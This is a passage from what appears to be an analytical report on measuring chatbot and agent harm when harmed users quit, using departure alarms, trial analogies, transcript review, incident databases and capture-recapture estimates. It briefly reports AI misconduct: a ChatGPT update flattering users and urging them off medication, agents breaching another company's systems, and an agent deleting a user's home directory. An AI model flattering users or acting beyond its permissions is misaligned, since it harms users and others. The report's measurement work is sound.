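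Lindon and Kallus (2026) work by calendar date in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*. They consider experiments in which a company randomly gives each user one of two versions of a product, and the version affects whether an outcome happens, when it happens and how large it is. Their confidence sequence covers the difference in what the company would have earned by a given date if everyone had received one version rather than the other. It doesn't require users' behaviour to stay the same over time.

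The method counts an outcome as zero until it appears. This is correct for revenue, because a sale that hasn't happened has brought in no money. For harm, it would mean dividing the recorded harms by everyone who joined, and in the worked example that rate still falls.

### Alarms that count departures

The provider does know one thing about everyone who joined, which is whether they have left. It can therefore run a CUSUM or a confidence sequence on departures without assuming anything about the missing outcomes. There are at least three ways to build such an alarm:

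- An *upper-bound alarm* tracks the highest possible harm rate, counting every leaver as harmed.
- A *departure alarm* tracks the share of users who leave.
- A *composite alarm* counts recorded harms plus departures that nobody has explained, and treats those departures as provisional harms until the provider learns more.

For the composite, suppose that three-quarters of unharmed leavers give a harmless reason, such as cost, and that no harmed leavers do. The table compares the alarms after the harmful update with those in the case described earlier, where harm stays at 5% but a price rise drives out a quarter of the unharmed users.

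| | Before | After the harmful update | After a price rise instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm rate** | **5%** | **10%** | **5%** |
| Observed harm rate | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Upper bound | 24.0% | 28.0% | 28.8% |
| Departure rate | 22.5% | 27.0% | 27.3% |
| Composite rate | 9.8% | 14.5% | 10.9% |

The observed harm rate falls after the harmful update, while the other three measures rise. Departures rise by over seven standard errors, which is too much to plausibly be chance. Even the wide confidence sequence above would detect this rise after about 5,100 users of the new version, if the provider treated 22.5% as a fixed baseline.

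The upper bound is the least useful of the three. It was already far above a 3% limit before the update, so an alarm set at that limit would sound constantly. The provider could lower the bound by assuming that at most a certain share of leavers were harmed. But if that share were below 11%, the bound would fall after the update, because the drop in recorded harms would be larger than the harms assumed among the extra leavers.

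The composite rate separates the two causes best, since it rises by 4.8 points after the harmful update and 1.2 points after the price rise. This difference depends entirely on the reasons we assume users give for leaving. If harmed users also chose "too expensive" because it was the quickest option, the composite would miss them.

All these alarms work poorly for rare harms. When two groups of 10,000 users have departure rates like these, the difference between them varies by about 60 people through chance alone. An update that seriously injured 50 more people, all of whom left, could easily go unnoticed. Harms that keep people using the product would lower the departure rate, so a provider should also investigate an unexpected fall.

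### What happens when a trial counts exits as events

Simulated cancer trials show how a composite measure can mislead. In *Safety-Driven Response Adaptive Randomisation*, Chiaruttini, Pin and Villar (2025) designed a trial that gradually assigns more patients to the better-tolerated treatment. They based their simulations on a real trial of the chemotherapy drug capecitabine. The main question was whether a new treatment controlled the cancer about as well as the standard one.

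In one set of simulations, between 5% and 25% of patients had a side effect and then dropped out, so nobody recorded whether or when their cancer got worse. The researchers counted each of these patients as having got worse on the day they left.

The trial became more likely to reach a conclusion as more patients dropped out, although losing data normally has the opposite effect. When patients tolerated both treatments equally well, the chance of declaring the new treatment acceptable rose from 81% at the lowest drop-out rate to 87% at the highest. When they tolerated the new treatment somewhat better, it rose from 92% to 97%. Chiaruttini and colleagues warn against reading this as greater sensitivity. Counting drop-outs as events gave the trial more events to analyse, but it also meant that the trial measured a mixture of cancer control and tolerability instead of cancer control alone.

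The change can hide harm. In simulations, patients tolerated a treatment better, but their cancer progressed at twice the rate. The treatment was wrongly accepted in more than 80% of the simulated trials, although the trial design was supposed to limit that error to about 5%.

A provider that used a composite rate to choose between two chatbots could make the same mistake. Suppose a companion chatbot harms 10% of its users by making them dependent, and only 5% leave. Its composite rate is at most 15%. A duller chatbot that harms 2% and loses 20% for no stated reason would have a rate of at least 20% and look worse. A composite rate is therefore better suited to detecting changes in one product than to ranking products.

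### Finding out what set off the alarm

A departure alarm counts exits without recording their causes, so it can't distinguish harm from a price rise. In the table, the two departure rates are almost the same. A new competitor or the end of the school year could have a similar effect.

The provider can rule out some of these explanations by first releasing the update to a random half of its users. A price rise or a new competitor would affect both halves, so a lasting difference in departures would come from the update or from chance. The method by Lindon and Kallus would suit this comparison, because a departure that hasn't happened yet can correctly be counted as zero. But the provider still wouldn't know why the update made people leave. They might have left because the new version refused more of their requests, which is annoying but usually not harmful.

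A follow-up sample can help distinguish the harmful update from the price rise. If the provider interviewed 200 random leavers, it would expect to find about 67 harmed people after the update and about 26 after the price rise. Even 50 interviews would usually be enough, with about 17 harmed people expected after the update and 6 after the price rise. A provider could keep the cost down by running the departure alarm all the time and starting interviews when it goes off. It would also need to interview a few leavers at other times, because some harms don't change the departure rate.

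The interviews can take months, and in the meantime the provider has to decide whether to pause the update. If the price is the cause, pausing would delay a harmless improvement, but if the update is the cause, continuing would harm another 500 people for every 10,000 who join.

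## What changes when the system is a chatbot or an agent?

An alarm that counts departures needs rules for what counts as one user and when that user has left. HIV clinics had fairly natural rules, because a patient was one person, usually with one record, and a missed appointment showed that something was wrong. Chatbots and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks, such as changing code or buying things) have no natural rule for either, so the provider has to choose its own, and the choice affects the measured harm rate. However, a chatbot company has transcripts of what people said before they left, which the clinics lacked.

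### People, accounts and runs

Injury and dependence happen to people, so the person is the right unit for measuring them. Providers mostly see accounts. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot, some with separate accounts for work and home and others sharing one account among three. Fifty people are harmed, no two of them on the same account, and all 50 stop using the chatbot:

| | People | Accounts | Harmed people, who all stop | Accounts that go silent |
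|---|---|---|---|---|
| One account each | 600 | 600 | 30 | 30 |
| Two accounts each | 100 | 200 | 5 | 10 |
| Three people per account | 300 | 100 | 15 | 0 |
| **All** | **1,000** | **900** | **50** | **40** |

The count of 40 silent accounts is close to 50 people only because two errors partly cancel. The provider counts five people twice and misses 15 whose households keep the account active. Even if it learned of all 50 harms, dividing them by 900 accounts would give 5.6% instead of 5%.

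Shared accounts are a known problem in usage data. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed two years of records from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to more than 300 models. They warn that some customers share an organisation's account and that a company's account may combine activity from several regions. They were trying to establish where users live, but shared accounts also hide how many users there are.

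Providers can sometimes link accounts. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that when the company bans someone, it may also ban that person's other accounts. In principle, the company could use the same links to count people rather than accounts, though this would reduce their privacy somewhat.

Agents add two more units, the task (what the user asked for) and the run (one attempt at it). If an agent completes 100 tasks but needs a second run for half of them, a third of its 150 runs failed but none of its tasks did. A failed run may still have deleted a file before the next one succeeded. A provider should therefore look for harm in every run, including failed ones, and attribute it to the task.

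### When has a user left?

A chatbot provider can usually define leaving only as a period of inactivity. The study of a bank's chatbot used a cut-off of ten days. OpenRouter's data show why any such cut-off will misclassify some people.

Aubakirova and colleagues grouped users by the month they first used a model and measured how many were active in each later month. Most groups shrank quickly. Even in the groups with some of the best retention, people who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, only about 40% were active in month five. But users who returned after a gap counted as active again, and in some groups that started with DeepSeek's models, the number of active users fell and then rose. In the group that started with DeepSeek R1 in April 2025, it rose around the third month. A provider that assumed users were gone after 30 days of inactivity would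 have been wrong about those who came back. The rise understates how many returned, because other people were leaving at the same time.

The researchers suggest that these users had tried other models and found that DeepSeek suited their work better. That is plausible, but the data contain no conversations, so a price change or a new project could also explain their behavior. Many of them may have stayed on OpenRouter and only switched models, much as some HIV patients lost to follow-up had moved to another clinic. The study didn't measure harm, so it can't show whether harmed users return less often than others.

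Suppose the provider in the worked example lists its leavers on day 100, to find everyone who left within the first 90 days. With a ten-day cut-off, it finds all 2,250 leavers but also lists 1,000 unharmed people who are only taking a break. A 60-day cut-off excludes those 1,000 people but misses everyone who left after day 40, which is half of the harmed leavers and half of the unharmed ones.

| | True leavers | Ten-day cut-off | 60-day cut-off |
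|---|---|---|---|
| People listed as leavers | 2,250 | 3,250 | 1,125 |
| Harmed people among them | 350 | 350 | 175 |
| People treated as stayers | 7,750 | 6,750 | 8,875 |
| Harms recorded among stayers | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| **Observed harm rate** | **1.9%** | **2.2%** | **1.7%** |
| **Harm rate after tracing the listed leavers** | **5.0%** | **5.0%** | **3.3%** |

The short cut-off wastes some interviews on people who haven't left. With 200 interviews, the margin of error grows from 1.1 to about 1.4 percentage points, but the estimate is still right on average. The long cut-off is worse because it counts 175 harmed people as unharmed stayers, so nobody interviews them. It also delays the interviews, and by day 60 a company that erases deleted chats within 30 days may have no chats left to check. A provider that plans to trace its leavers should choose a cut-off that is too short over one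 that is too long.

### What a transcript can record before someone leaves

If a user describes a harm in the conversation before quitting, the provider can still find out about it from the transcript, which is sometimes the only record. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who died after confiding suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Tracers interviewing her family might never have learned of those thoughts.

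In the worked example, 350 harmed people left before the provider recorded the harm. Suppose half of them mention it in their last conversations, and a classifier finds 80% of these mentions without false alarms. Searching those conversations would reveal another 140 harms, nearly doubling the observed harm rate from 1.9% to 3.7%. It would still miss the other 210 people.

OpenAI has changed what it searches for. In early 2025, its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article reprinted in Khaleej Times. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a small team that reviews conversations in which users plan to harm others, while the chatbot itself directs suicidal users to helplines.

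By April 2026, OpenAI was describing a broader system in which classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists flag accounts or conversations, and trained staff review them in context, including patterns over time. Reviewers can dismiss the case, refer it for deeper investigation or ban the user. OpenAI notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's and reviewers see possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may alert the parent.

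OpenAI's alignment blog describes another method, closer to measurement, in which AI judges read millions of conversations, explain what the model did wrong and assess the apparent effect on the user. The judges found problems that users complained about, problems suggested by a change in tone, and some that users seemed not to notice. The last kind matters most here because a person who doesn't know that advice was bad won't report it.

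Several things limit what this kind of review can reveal about the harm rate:

- Staff may not keep up. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep pace with the disturbing material in millions of messages. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covers a report that found failures in the alerts too.
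- Reviewers who read only flagged conversations can't tell how much harm the classifiers missed. For that, they would also have to read a random sample of the rest.
- A ban ends the person's record. If the person later comes to harm, the company that banned them is unlikely to find out.
- A transcript shows what someone typed, which may not reveal whether they were harmed. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, argues that two people from the same demographic group can read the same reply differently and that only one may be hurt by it. This is a position paper about harms that people can recognise in themselves, and it offers no estimate of how often reviewers get them wrong.

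The Brooks case adds that a harm can be obvious in a transcript without anyone acting on it.

According to leaked documents described in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), people also read real chats, some containing sensitive personal information, to improve OpenAI's models. *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that OpenAI removes usernames from these chats, and that opting out doesn't remove earlier chats that were already eligible. The reviewed chats may therefore include some from people who have since left. But a contractor who found a serious harm in a chat without a username would have no obvious way to learn what happened next.

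### Why a weekly rate can look low

Dividing the number of cases by the week's active users, as OpenAI did in its estimates of distress, can make a problem look rare even when the provider detects every case.

Suppose 1,000 people start using a chatbot every week. Fifty of them have a crisis in their first week, which the provider detects, and quit at the end of that week. The other 950 stay for 20 weeks. From week 20 on, the chatbot has 50 + 950 × 20, or 19,050, active users each week, and 50 of them are in crisis. The weekly crisis rate is 0.26%, although 5% of the people who join have a crisis.

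If the same 50 people stayed for 20 weeks and showed signs of crisis throughout, the weekly count would include 1,000 people in crisis among 20,000 active users, or 5%. The weekly rate differs nineteenfold between the two cases, but the share of people affected is the same. Epidemiologists distinguish *prevalence*, the share of people who have a condition at a given time, from *incidence*, the rate at which people newly develop it.

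An update that made people in crisis quit sooner would lower the weekly crisis rate without preventing any crises. Dividing by the number of people who joined avoids this problem. A provider that already detects crises can do this without collecting new data on harm.

### Runs that end early

Agents make it easy to repeat the mistake of counting only stayers. A run may end because the agent finishes, hits a time limit, or loses control to a user who cancels it or takes over. The finished runs are the easiest to score, since they have a result to check. But users have more reason to interrupt an agent that is doing damage, as in this invented example of 1,000 coding runs:

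| How the run ended | Runs | Runs that caused damage | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished | 800 | 16 | 2% |
| Time limit | 80 | 12 | 15% |
| User took over | 70 | 28 | 40% |
| User cancelled | 50 | 14 | 28% |
| **All** | **1,000** | **70** | **7%** |

A provider that scored only finished runs would report a damage rate of 2%, when the true rate is 7%. Suppose it then makes the stop button more prominent, and users cancel eight of the 16 damaging runs that would otherwise have finished, but only after the damage is done. The reported rate falls to 8 in 792, or 1.0%, even though 70 runs still cause damage.

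This gap is easier to close than the one left by departing users, because the provider usually still has a log of the interrupted run. The provider can score a random sample of those runs and weight them, as in double sampling. The log may not show all the damage, but it is a much better starting point than an inactive account.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients with incomplete follow-up, can also use data from agent runs that stop early. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) applied it to 84,540 runs by agents built on eight language models. The task imitated the marshmallow experiment from psychology. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward, which ended the run, or wait for a larger one at the end. Taking the small reward counted as a failure, and about one run in six failed.

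They treated runs that reached step 20 without failing as censored at that point. A Kaplan–Meier curve then showed the share of runs that had not yet failed after each step. They also modelled the *hazard*, the chance of failing at a step for a run that had lasted until then:

log odds of failing at step t = baseline for step t + effects of the model and conditions

This gives more information than a final score. For example, about 6% of agents took the reward at the start, so a sizeable share of the failures were not caused by agents' behavior getting worse over a long run.

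Stopping every run at step 20 is administrative censoring, so it does not bias the results here. The results are valid for failures within 20 steps but do not cover longer runs. In this game, an agent that reaches the step limit has succeeded, whereas a coding agent that reaches a limit may leave a job unfinished. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that their controlled setting is no substitute for deployment.

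A takeover differs from a fixed limit because a user may step in when a run is going wrong. Suppose users take over 20 of 100 runs at step 10, and eight of the other 80 fail by step 20. If an analyst treats the takeovers like a fixed limit, the Kaplan–Meier method gives a failure rate of 8 in 80, or 10%. But if 15 of the 20 would have failed without help, the agent's failure rate when left alone is 23%. As with hospital patients whom doctors treat after a warning, nobody sees what would have happened without the intervention. A provider can avoid guessing at this by reporting takeovers as a separate outcome.

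### Harm that appears later or falls on someone else

Some damage appears only after the run has ended. A code change may pass every test and then fail weeks later under heavy traffic, and a customer may not notice that an agent ordered the wrong part until it arrives. The run's log will show success in both cases.

The victim may also be someone who never used the agent, such as a customer of the website that crashed. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, pointed to OpenAI's breach of systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The article says he resigned amid a series of disclosures about OpenAI's agents acting without authorisation.

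The harm rate used so far covers only people who started using a system, so it omits these victims no matter how carefully the provider follows its users. Adding them to the numerator wouldn't work, because one run could harm thousands of people and push the rate above 100%. A provider would do better to report harm to others separately, for example as the number of damaging incidents per 1,000 tasks.

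For some of these harms, a provider could check what became of the agent's work instead of calling people. It could draw a random sample of tasks, including interrupted ones, and after 60 days count how many *commits* (saved code changes) someone had reverted, or undone. For purchases, it could count refunds. This idea comes from tracing patients, and the medical evidence doesn't show how well it would work for agents.

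A revert is an imperfect sign of a fault. Suppose 60 of 1,000 commits are faulty, and people revert half of those along with 1% of the sound ones. The revert rate is 3.9%, but the provider can correct it:

share faulty = (revert rate − share of sound commits reverted) ÷ (share of faulty commits reverted − share of sound commits reverted)

Here that is (3.9% − 1%) ÷ (50% − 1%), or 5.9%, close to the true 6%. To estimate the 50% and the 1%, the provider would need experts to examine a random sample of commits periodically, because the shares can change. If a bad agent makes people abandon their projects, nobody reverts the faulty commits, so the revert rate falls as the harm grows.

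The check has other gaps. Programmers often fix a fault with a new commit instead of reverting the old one. Some customers ask for refunds because they changed their minds, and many don't bother to claim small amounts. Neither reverts nor refunds would reveal a leaked password. The most awkward gap is that people who stop using an agent will often disconnect it from their code and shopping accounts, so the provider loses access when it most needs to check. The provider could ask for permission to make one later check when the user first connects the agent, much as a chatbot company could ask for a phone number at sign-up.

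### Comparing models when users choose them

Providers also use their records to decide which of two models is safer. If users choose their own model, comparing overall failure rates can mislead even when no outcomes are missing. Suppose two identical coding models each fail on 20% of hard tasks and 5% of easy ones. If users give the first model 80 hard tasks and 20 easy ones, and the second 20 hard tasks and 80 easy ones, the first fails 17% of the time and the second 8%.

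Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, prove that a provider can correct for this by combining two other sources. In a small experiment, it assigns models at random and learns how people score a given output for a given request. It then runs each model again on saved requests and uses those scores to estimate how users would have rated the new outputs. A model's value for request x is

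value = average of r(x, m) over the outputs m that the model produces for x

where r(x, m) is the average score in the experiment for output m. The usage logs can make the estimate more precise afterwards, but however large they are, the comparison gets its validity from the experiment.

The proof covers only single exchanges in which the model has no memory of the user, so it doesn't cover a companion chatbot, whose effects build up over months. It also requires scores from the people harmed in the experiment. If they quit before giving one, r(x, m) describes only those who stayed, and running the models again can't recover the missing scores.

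Experiments on live users have a different problem, because a model's replies change what people ask next. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example with 100 users per model. Everyone begins by requesting a routine email. Users who get an unusable reply stop, those who get a generic one make another routine request, and those who get an excellent one make a difficult request. Both models give 90 usable first replies, but the newer model gives far more excellent ones, so 80 of its users go on to a difficult request, compared with 10 for the older model. The newer model is better at difficult requests and equally good at routine ones, but its success rate on second requests is lower (72% compared with 83%) because more of them are difficult.

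The numbers are invented and the main results are mathematical, so they show what can happen, not how often. Users also leave the data in this example, since the ten people per model who got an unusable reply made no second request. Analysts sometimes discard the first days of an experiment to let the novelty wear off. Li warns that this gives more weight to later requests, where the two groups may differ more. It would also discard the only data on people who tried the new version once and quit.

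### Too many heavy users

Li also lists heavy-user bias among the known problems of online experiments. A short experiment usually enrols people as they show up, so it tends to over-represent frequent users. Suppose 1,000 of a chatbot's 10,000 users open it every day, and the other 9,000 open it on one random day out of every 30. A one-week experiment would enrol all 1,000 heavy users but only about 2,100 of the others. Heavy users would make up 32% of the participants, although they are 10% of all users.

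The experiment can overestimate or underestimate the harm. If an update makes 8% of heavy users dependent and 1% of the others, the true rate is 1.7%, but the experiment would estimate 3.3%. If the update instead leads to bad advice that harms 1% of heavy users and 5% of the others, who have less practice at spotting mistakes, the true rate is 4.6%, but the experiment would estimate 3.7%. Random assignment makes the experiment's two arms comparable with each other but not representative of everyone who uses the product.

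Heavy users deserve separate attention. According to the MIT Media Lab's copy of the New York Times article, a study by the lab and OpenAI had troubling findings about them, although some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and poorly designed. The findings don't establish that heavy use caused harm, since people who are already struggling may use a chatbot more.

A provider can correct for how often people use the product by weighting the two groups back to their real sizes, but this doesn't account for people who quit before the experiment began. To include them, the provider would have to assign versions at sign-up and follow everyone for the full 90 days, even those who never opened the chatbot again.

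## Can reports from outside the product find those who left?

A person who has quit a chatbot can still complain to a regulator, post about it online, answer a survey, sue or see a doctor. If the person has died, relatives can do some of these things for them. These sources don't require continued use of the chatbot, so they can include people who have left, but each source misses other people.

| Source | How it can include a leaver | Who is likely to be missing |
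|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Former users and relatives can write in | People who don't blame the product or don't know where to complain |
| Incident databases | Contributors submit news about the case | People whose harm never made the news |
| Social media | Former users can post | People who keep it private or don't use the site |
| Population surveys | Interviewers contact people regardless of what they use now | People who have died, are too ill to answer or refuse |
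| Court cases | Families can sue after a death | People without a lawyer or good evidence |
| Medical records | Doctors record injuries and deaths | People who never see a doctor, and patients whose doctor doesn't ask about chatbots |

Of these sources, only surveys readily give a harm rate, because they also reach people who weren't harmed. Suppose interviewers contact 10,000 adults at random and 2,000 have used the chatbot from the worked example. About 450 of those users will have left, and about 70 of the 450 will have been harmed. That is enough to estimate the rate of a common harm, but if the harm affected one user in 10,000, the survey would probably find nobody who had experienced it.

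Medical records document outcomes well, including deaths, but a doctor who treats an overdose may never learn that a chatbot suggested the dose. Linking the record to the conversation would require knowing who the person is and, in most cases, getting their consent.

### Six steps into an incident database

Two public databases collect reports of AI incidents of all kinds. Volunteers submit news articles and other documents to the AI Incident Database, and human editors review them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses language models to sort news stories automatically. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six steps that a harm must pass to enter such a database:

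1. The harm happens and someone is able to detect it.
2. Someone recognises that an AI system played a part.
3. Someone makes a record, and the record survives.
4. The record reaches a person who reports it.
5. The database picks up the report.
6. The report fits the database's definition of an incident.

The losses compound from step to step. If half of the harms that reached each step passed it, only 1.6% would pass all six, or about eight of the 500 harmed people in the worked example.

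Sudden, dramatic harms in English-speaking countries, such as a fatal self-driving crash that a regulator investigates, are the most likely to get through these steps. Slow or scattered harms rarely do. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few speak English. No single victim can afford to pursue a case, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone notices the pattern. A chatbot user who follows bad advice, falls ill and stops using the product would probably fail at the second step, by not connecting the illness with the advice, or at the third, by deleting the chat.

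The databases' contents also depend on who reads the news. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the AI Incident Database, it held 1,460 incidents, and 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. The OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents, but it can count one event several times if articles about it appear more than four days apart.

### More harm in total, less per conversation

A rising count of incidents can mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that journalists have become more interested in it. Mengesha and colleagues try to separate these explanations by estimating harm and *exposure* (the opportunity for harm to occur) in two periods. They call a trend "escalating" if harm per exposure rises while exposure grows or holds steady, and "mitigating" if exposure grows while harm per exposure falls or holds steady.

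Their main case study is about conversations in which Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They wanted to know how many of these conversations, in 2024 and in 2025, included a chatbot encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them.

The databases were little help. After removing duplicates and general stories, the researchers found one harmed person in the OECD monitor for 2024 and four for 2025. In the AI Incident Database, an automated count rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Two general reports caused almost all of the increase, and one of them covered OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking.

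The researchers therefore built an estimate from other figures. They put the number of Americans using any chatbot each week at 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week, OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT. From OpenAI's published test results, they inferred that 60% of replies in such conversations were poor until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave 4 million relevant conversations in 2024, 2.4 million of them with poor replies, and 12 million in 2025, 4 million of them with poor replies. The number with poor replies rose by two-thirds, but their share fell from 60% to 33%, so the researchers classed the trend as mitigating.

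How well this holds up depends on which input is wrong:

| | Relevant conversations, 2024 and 2025 | With a poor reply, 2024 and 2025 | Change in total | Change per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Published estimate** | 4m, 12m | 2.4m, 4m | +67% | −44% |
| Other chatbots, with a third of conversations in 2025, did not improve | 4m, 12m | 2.4m, 5.1m | +111% | −30% |
| OpenAI's tests missed half of the poor replies in 2025 only | 4m, 12m | 2.4m, 8m | +233% | +11% |
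| The share of users in crisis was twice as high in 2024 | 8m, 12m | 4.8m, 4m | −17% | −44% |

The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of poor replies, so an error in the number of conversations cancels out of the harm per conversation. The fall in harm per conversation depends almost entirely on OpenAI's grading of its own models. It would still hold if other companies' chatbots had not improved, but not if the 2025 grades contained a large error. The rise in total harm is more fragile in another respect, because it requires relevant conversations to have grown at least 1.8-fold. OpenAI published the 0.15% figure in October 2025, and nobody knows whether it was right for 2024.

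Annual totals also hide a fall in the weekly number of conversations with a poor reply. The same inputs imply about 31,000 per week in January 2024 and about 29,000 in December 2025, but the 2025 total was higher because use kept growing for seven months before the better models arrived. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period.

They estimate a 59% chance that "mitigating" is the right label, using rough guesses for the margins of error. The simulation behind that figure treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, although one was calculated from the other.

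A more basic problem with using the estimate to find people who left is that it starts from weekly active users, so it has the same bias as other weekly rates when people in crisis quit early. It also counts bad replies rather than injuries, and doesn't track what happened to anyone afterwards.

### The flattery that users reported in public

The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users had done well in OpenAI's ratings and usage figures. People outside the company noticed the problem within days. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* recounts how they posted examples of ChatGPT agreeing with conspiracy theories and encouraging users to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had withdrawn the update by 29 April.

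Reports of this problem spread unusually easily because it affected nearly everyone, fitted in a screenshot and was often funny. Likes and reposts on Twitter also gave a rough count of how many people had seen the same thing. Around the same time, Reddit threads described severe mental health crises that seemed to follow long periods of ChatGPT use, but these threads didn't lead to a comparably quick response. The paper suggests this was because the crises were harder to fix and because Reddit presents individual stories, which look less like a pattern. It acknowledges that the second explanation is speculative.

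The episode is good evidence that public posts can reveal a harm that a company's own signals miss, but weak evidence that they can find users who have left, because anyone posting a new screenshot is still using the product.

*Aggregated individual reporting* proposes a deliberate way to collect reports from outside the product. People affected by a particular system report specific experiences, an organisation combines the reports over time to look for patterns, and certain patterns lead to action. Two American systems illustrate why combining reports matters. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond, but according to the paper, no enforcement or new law is known to have come from analysing the complaints together. VAERS, the vaccine reporting system, is used to find side effects that people report more often than expected.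 Doctors had noticed individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination, and later analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the extra risk was mainly in younger men.

A reporting system for chatbots could include people who have left if its form didn't require an account and relatives could also use it. A company that runs its own system can fix its product quickly, but it can also ignore the reports, as OpenAI's support team did when Allan Brooks wrote to it. An outside body can put pressure on the company but needs funding, and several such projects have closed.

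Suppose 4% of harmed people in the worked example file a report, whether or not they have left. The organisation would receive 20 reports before the update and 40 after it, so reports would double as harm doubled, while the provider's dashboard showed an improvement. But if a news story tripled the share of harmed people who report, reports would rise from 20 to 60 with no change in harm. A jump in reports is therefore a reason to start interviewing people who left, but it is a poor estimate of how many were harmed.

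### Searching Reddit for harm

If people already describe their experiences elsewhere, it may be unnecessary to wait for them to fill in a form. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches for such descriptions. They collected 5.7 million posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 on 1,000 Reddit forums, and used a language model to pick out 575,000 about harm from AI. These included posts expressing anxiety about AI as well as posts about harm that had already happened.

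The model then summarised each post and extracted short phrases for the problems in it, such as "API token leaks". It merged similar phrases, sorted the most common 20,000 into 12 categories with 47 subcategories, and assigned each post to one or more of them. The researchers gave it no existing list of AI harms, so that the categories would come from the posts.

They tested the first step on 100 posts, half of which the model had flagged. About 70% of the flagged posts were about harm, and they report that the model found 97% of all the posts about harm. That second figure is probably too high for Reddit as a whole, because the full collection had about nine unflagged posts for every flagged one. In the test, one of the 50 unflagged posts, or 2%, was about harm. If the same was true of the roughly 5.1 million unflagged posts in the full collection, the model missed about 100,000 posts about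 harm and found about 400,000, or 80% of the total. Both the 97% and the 80% are uncertain because they depend on a single missed post.

General frustration appeared in 45% of the posts about harm, errors and fabrications in 16%, and psychological distress in 14%. Some of the harms were more specific than those on expert lists of AI risks. About 8,500 posts expressed grief over a chatbot companion that a company had changed or withdrawn. These posts peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and initially withdrew GPT-4o, and in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. Posts about agents acting without permission rose steeply in early 2026. In one, a user reported that an agent had deleted their entire home directory while they were away.

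At least some of the people who wrote these reports had stopped using the product. One had used a chatbot as a therapist, then deleted the chats and the account, and was now terrified that the conversations would leak. A provider measuring harm among its active users would have missed this person.

Rowe and colleagues say such problems were visible in the data within days, far sooner than in formal reports. But they analysed the posts afterwards and explained the peaks using events whose dates they already knew. A fairer test would run the system live and count its false alarms as well as the problems it finds.

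The system can't produce a harm rate, because one person may post ten times and nobody knows how many users could have posted. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, so the researchers expect to miss harms to older people, women, people who don't speak English and marginalised groups. People who died or never realised that a chatbot had harmed them won't post about it. The researchers also left out comments, where someone might admit to a bad experience without starting a thread about it.

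### Estimating how many people are on neither list

With two incomplete lists of harmed people, researchers can sometimes estimate how many are on neither. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals, and epidemiologists use it to count cases of disease.

Suppose a regulator has complaints from 120 harmed people and a hospital study has identified 80, and 16 people are on both lists. The complaints include 16 of the hospital's 80, or 20%. If they also include 20% of all harmed people, the total is 120 ÷ 0.2, or 600. In general,

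total = people on list A × people on list B ÷ people on both

The two lists include 184 different people, so the estimate implies that another 416 are on neither. Only 16 people are on both lists, so chance alone makes the estimate uncertain. A 95% interval for the total would run from roughly 350 to 800.

The method assumes that being on one list makes a person neither more nor less likely to be on the other. To see what happens otherwise, let θ be the odds of being on the hospital's list for people who complained, divided by the odds for people who didn't. Then

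total = 184 + 416 × θ

If θ is 1, the lists are independent and the total is 600. If people with worse injuries are more likely both to complain and to go to hospital, θ might be 2 and the true total 1,016, so the usual estimate of 600 would be far too low. If people who are getting hospital treatment are too ill to complain, θ might be 0.5 and the total 392, so the estimate would be too high. The two lists look the same in all three cases, so we can't estimate θ from them and must treat it as another sensitivity parameter.

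A third list helps test whether pairs of lists are related, but the test requires a further assumption about how all three are related. Adding more lists cannot help count people who had no chance of being on any of them, such as someone who told nobody and never saw a doctor.

For AI harms, choosing the lists would be difficult. The two incident databases rely on much of the same news coverage, so a case in one is more likely to be in the other, which would make the estimate too low. Reddit posts and court records are less closely related, but a pseudonym is hard to match to a plaintiff's name. If four of the 16 people on both lists went unmatched, the overlap would appear to be 12 and the estimate would rise from 600 to 800.

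The method works best when one of the lists is a random sample. If a survey of randomly chosen adults found 80 harmed people, 16 of whom had complained, 20% would be a fair estimate of the share of harmed people who complain. Random sampling would make the lists independent, provided that those selected answered truthfully and complainers were no more willing than others to take part.

### What the law requires after release

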